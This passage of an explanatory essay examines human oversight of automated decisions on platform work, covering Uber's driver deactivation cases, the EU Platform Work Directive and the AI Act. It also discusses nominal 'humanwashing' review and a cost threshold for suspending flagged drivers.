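The drivers did not immediately get their explanation after winning the appeal. According to their union, ADCU, the District Court confirmed on 5 October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling. Eurofound puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

A much larger penalty followed in 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions to disconnect drivers. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* reports that Uber's systems scored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and deactivated drivers at certain thresholds. Drivers didn't know a machine had made the decision, which made it hard to contest. According to Just Auto, Uber has appealed.

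In 2026 the foundation WIE International brought a collective action on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries over pay and the allocation of trips. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber decides both without human involvement and that no exception to Article 22 applies. The foundation wants Uber to stop this practice and compensate the drivers.

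Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, the share was 66.7%, with an average loss of £5,337. These estimates are preliminary and come from one side of the dispute. The foundation obtained the data through access requests, and drivers who suspect a loss are probably more likely to request their data. The averages appear to leave out the drivers whose earnings rose.

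The main legal question may be whether automation is necessary to perform the contract, one of the exceptions in Article 22. Nobody could review every pairing of a driver and a passenger in the few seconds available. If the exception applies, Uber could keep allocating trips by computer but would have to let drivers contest the results afterwards.

### The worker contests and another person overrides

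*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, removes the limit that Metikoš criticised. Article 2 covers automated systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, so a platform can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve what the software proposes. The rules on algorithmic management also protect self-employed people, although Article 11 excludes those who count as "business users" under another EU law.

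**Article 9**, on transparency, requires the platform to tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which kinds of decision its systems take or support. The platform must list the main parameters and their relative importance, explain how the worker's own data or behaviour affects the outcome, and state the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. It must also tell workers about changes that affect their working conditions before making them.

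**Article 10**, on oversight, requires the platform to evaluate how individual decisions affect workers at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. The platform must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to do this, "including for overriding automated decisions". The article protects these staff from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their work. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

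Article 11 entitles the worker to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For a suspension or a refusal of payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

Articles 22 and 23 protect workers from retaliation. If a worker presents facts suggesting that the platform ended the contract because the worker used these rights, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason.

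These articles separate the person who may contest a decision from the person who may override it:

| Person | What the Directive provides | Power over the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker | Explanation, review and protection from retaliation | Can contest it but not change it |
| Contact person | Authority to discuss and clarify the reasons | None stated |
| Oversight staff | Authority to override and protection from dismissal | Can replace the computer's decision |
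| Person who decides on suspensions | The final decision on each suspension | Can refuse to suspend |

In SPECTRA V2, too, the radar controller had no veto, but a colleague did. Radar controllers knew and trusted that colleague, whereas a driver may never speak to the employee who can restore their account.

The separation makes sense because a driver who could cancel their own suspension would do so even if they had committed fraud. The driver has the information but also a personal stake, so somebody else has to weigh what the driver says. This works only if the information reaches someone who can override the decision. Article 11 doesn't require the contact person or the reviewer to be one of the staff who can override decisions under Article 10, so a platform could employ a helpful contact person who has to pass every objection to a department the driver can't reach.

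Article 11 doesn't require the platform to restore a driver's account during the review, so a driver who is right may lose several weeks of work. The deadlines are also inconsistent. The platform must reply within two weeks of the request, but must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. If a driver asks for a review ten days after the decision, the platform may reply on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the mistake.

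A two-week review comes too late to save the fare for a single trip, but it could reveal a fault that affects many trips. Article 11 requires platforms to change or stop using a system if necessary to avoid further violations of workers' rights.

### Four countries on time

The directive binds the member states, which have to write it into national law before workers can rely on it against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026. Four of the 27 states met it, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026): Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted the same states except Lithuania, and found that eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft.

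444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had complied with parts of the Directive. The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, and the court may fine them.

Implementing the rules on time doesn't guarantee strong protection. ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026) reports that Estonia planned to implement only the required minimum, though its economy minister expected that platforms would have to justify blocking an account. Until the other states act, most platform workers in the EU have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

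### What the AI Act requires of the design

The EU's AI Act approaches the same problem through the design of the system. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that assign work on the basis of a person's behaviour or traits. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
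- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for example with a stop button

Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. National Law Review notes the similarity to the Platform Work Directive. But neither article of the AI Act protects overseers from dismissal for overriding the system more often than their employer would like.

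These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Overriding a decision and stopping the system suit different faults. If one driver has lost an account by mistake, the overseer needs to reverse that decision. Stopping the whole system would leave every driver without trips, so it makes sense only if the system has failed badly. The second item in the list is harder to achieve than it sounds. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, many participants missed their computer's failures even though they knew it was unreliable.

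### Humans who make a system look safe

A company can satisfy a demand for human oversight on paper while the human changes nothing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this to greenwashing and argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes AI systems sound safe without explaining what the human does or whether that has any effect.

The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a person and the person's commands go back to the machine. Wilson and colleagues object that most decision systems have no such return path. A reviewer may be "in the loop" only in the everyday sense of being kept informed about a decision, without controlling it. They also point out that the GDPR gives companies a reason to mention a human, because some of its protections apply only to fully automated decisions.

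They draw on Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms assume, without evidence, that people can do the job. On this view a nominal overseer makes things worse, because agencies can adopt flawed algorithms on the strength of a human appearing to be in charge, and then avoid accountability for the harm. The overseer may also be blamed, another case of the responsibility-authority double bind.

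Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that, on average, humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. Where the AI was better than the humans, adding a human reduced performance.

This finding is a serious problem for anyone who expects human review to improve accuracy, but it is an average. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial probably improved on the software's flags, but they were experts who had the image in front of them and whose instructions allowed them to disagree. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score and a button has none of these advantages.

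There is little evidence of how often platform reviewers change a decision. Uber could have provided some in the deactivation case, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that it gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted between a temporary block and the final decision. Wilson and colleagues propose, as future work, surveys of how often people override AI systems.

Even a published reversal rate would be hard to interpret. If reviewers reverse 2% of proposed suspensions, the software may be right 98% of the time, or the reviewers may be approving nearly everything, right or wrong. A platform could find out by giving a random sample of flagged accounts to other reviewers, who would speak to the drivers but not see the software's recommendation. If they correctly cleared 20% of the drivers, the ordinary reviewers would be catching at most a tenth of the software's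 mistakes. The evaluation every two years under Article 10 would be a good time for such a test, but the Directive does not require the test.

### Are competence and authority enough?

Defenders of the new laws can reply that these laws already address nominal oversight by requiring overseers to have competence, training and authority. The Directive also requires sufficient staff and protects overseers from dismissal. It removes one motive for humanwashing, since its rights apply whether or not a human takes part in the decision.

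This reply is partly convincing. An employee who risks dismissal for reversing decisions has little real authority, and Article 10 addresses that directly. But its separate rule that a human being must decide on suspensions sets no standard for how that person decides. On a literal reading, someone who clicks "confirm" 200 times a shift might satisfy the rule, unless courts require real involvement, as the Amsterdam court did under the GDPR.

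A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper review, including a phone call, takes 12 minutes, the platform needs five times as many reviewers. Without them, reviewers have the authority to override the algorithm but too little time to use it, much as the Ethiopian crew had a trim wheel that was too hard to turn. Much will depend on how strictly regulators interpret the Directive's requirement of "sufficient human resources".

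Competence and authority also don't determine whose losses the reviewer considers. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged driver is a fraudster, *F* the loss from leaving a fraudster on the platform, and *W* the loss from suspending an honest driver. Suspension is the better choice if

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*W*

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than *W*/(*F* + *W*). Suppose a fraudster costs the platform €500, while losing an honest driver costs it only €50. A reviewer who considers only the platform's losses will suspend anyone with more than a 9% chance of being a fraudster. If the honest driver also loses €3,000 in income and the reviewer counts that, the threshold rises to 86%.

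A driver who is probably innocent can therefore lose their account even after a careful review by a competent employee with full authority. More training would not prevent this, but making the platform pay for the driver's losses could. If the platform had to compensate every driver it wrongly suspended, its own threshold would also be 86%. If only one in ten claimed compensation, the threshold would be about 41%, so the effect depends heavily on whether drivers know how to contest a suspension and can afford to.
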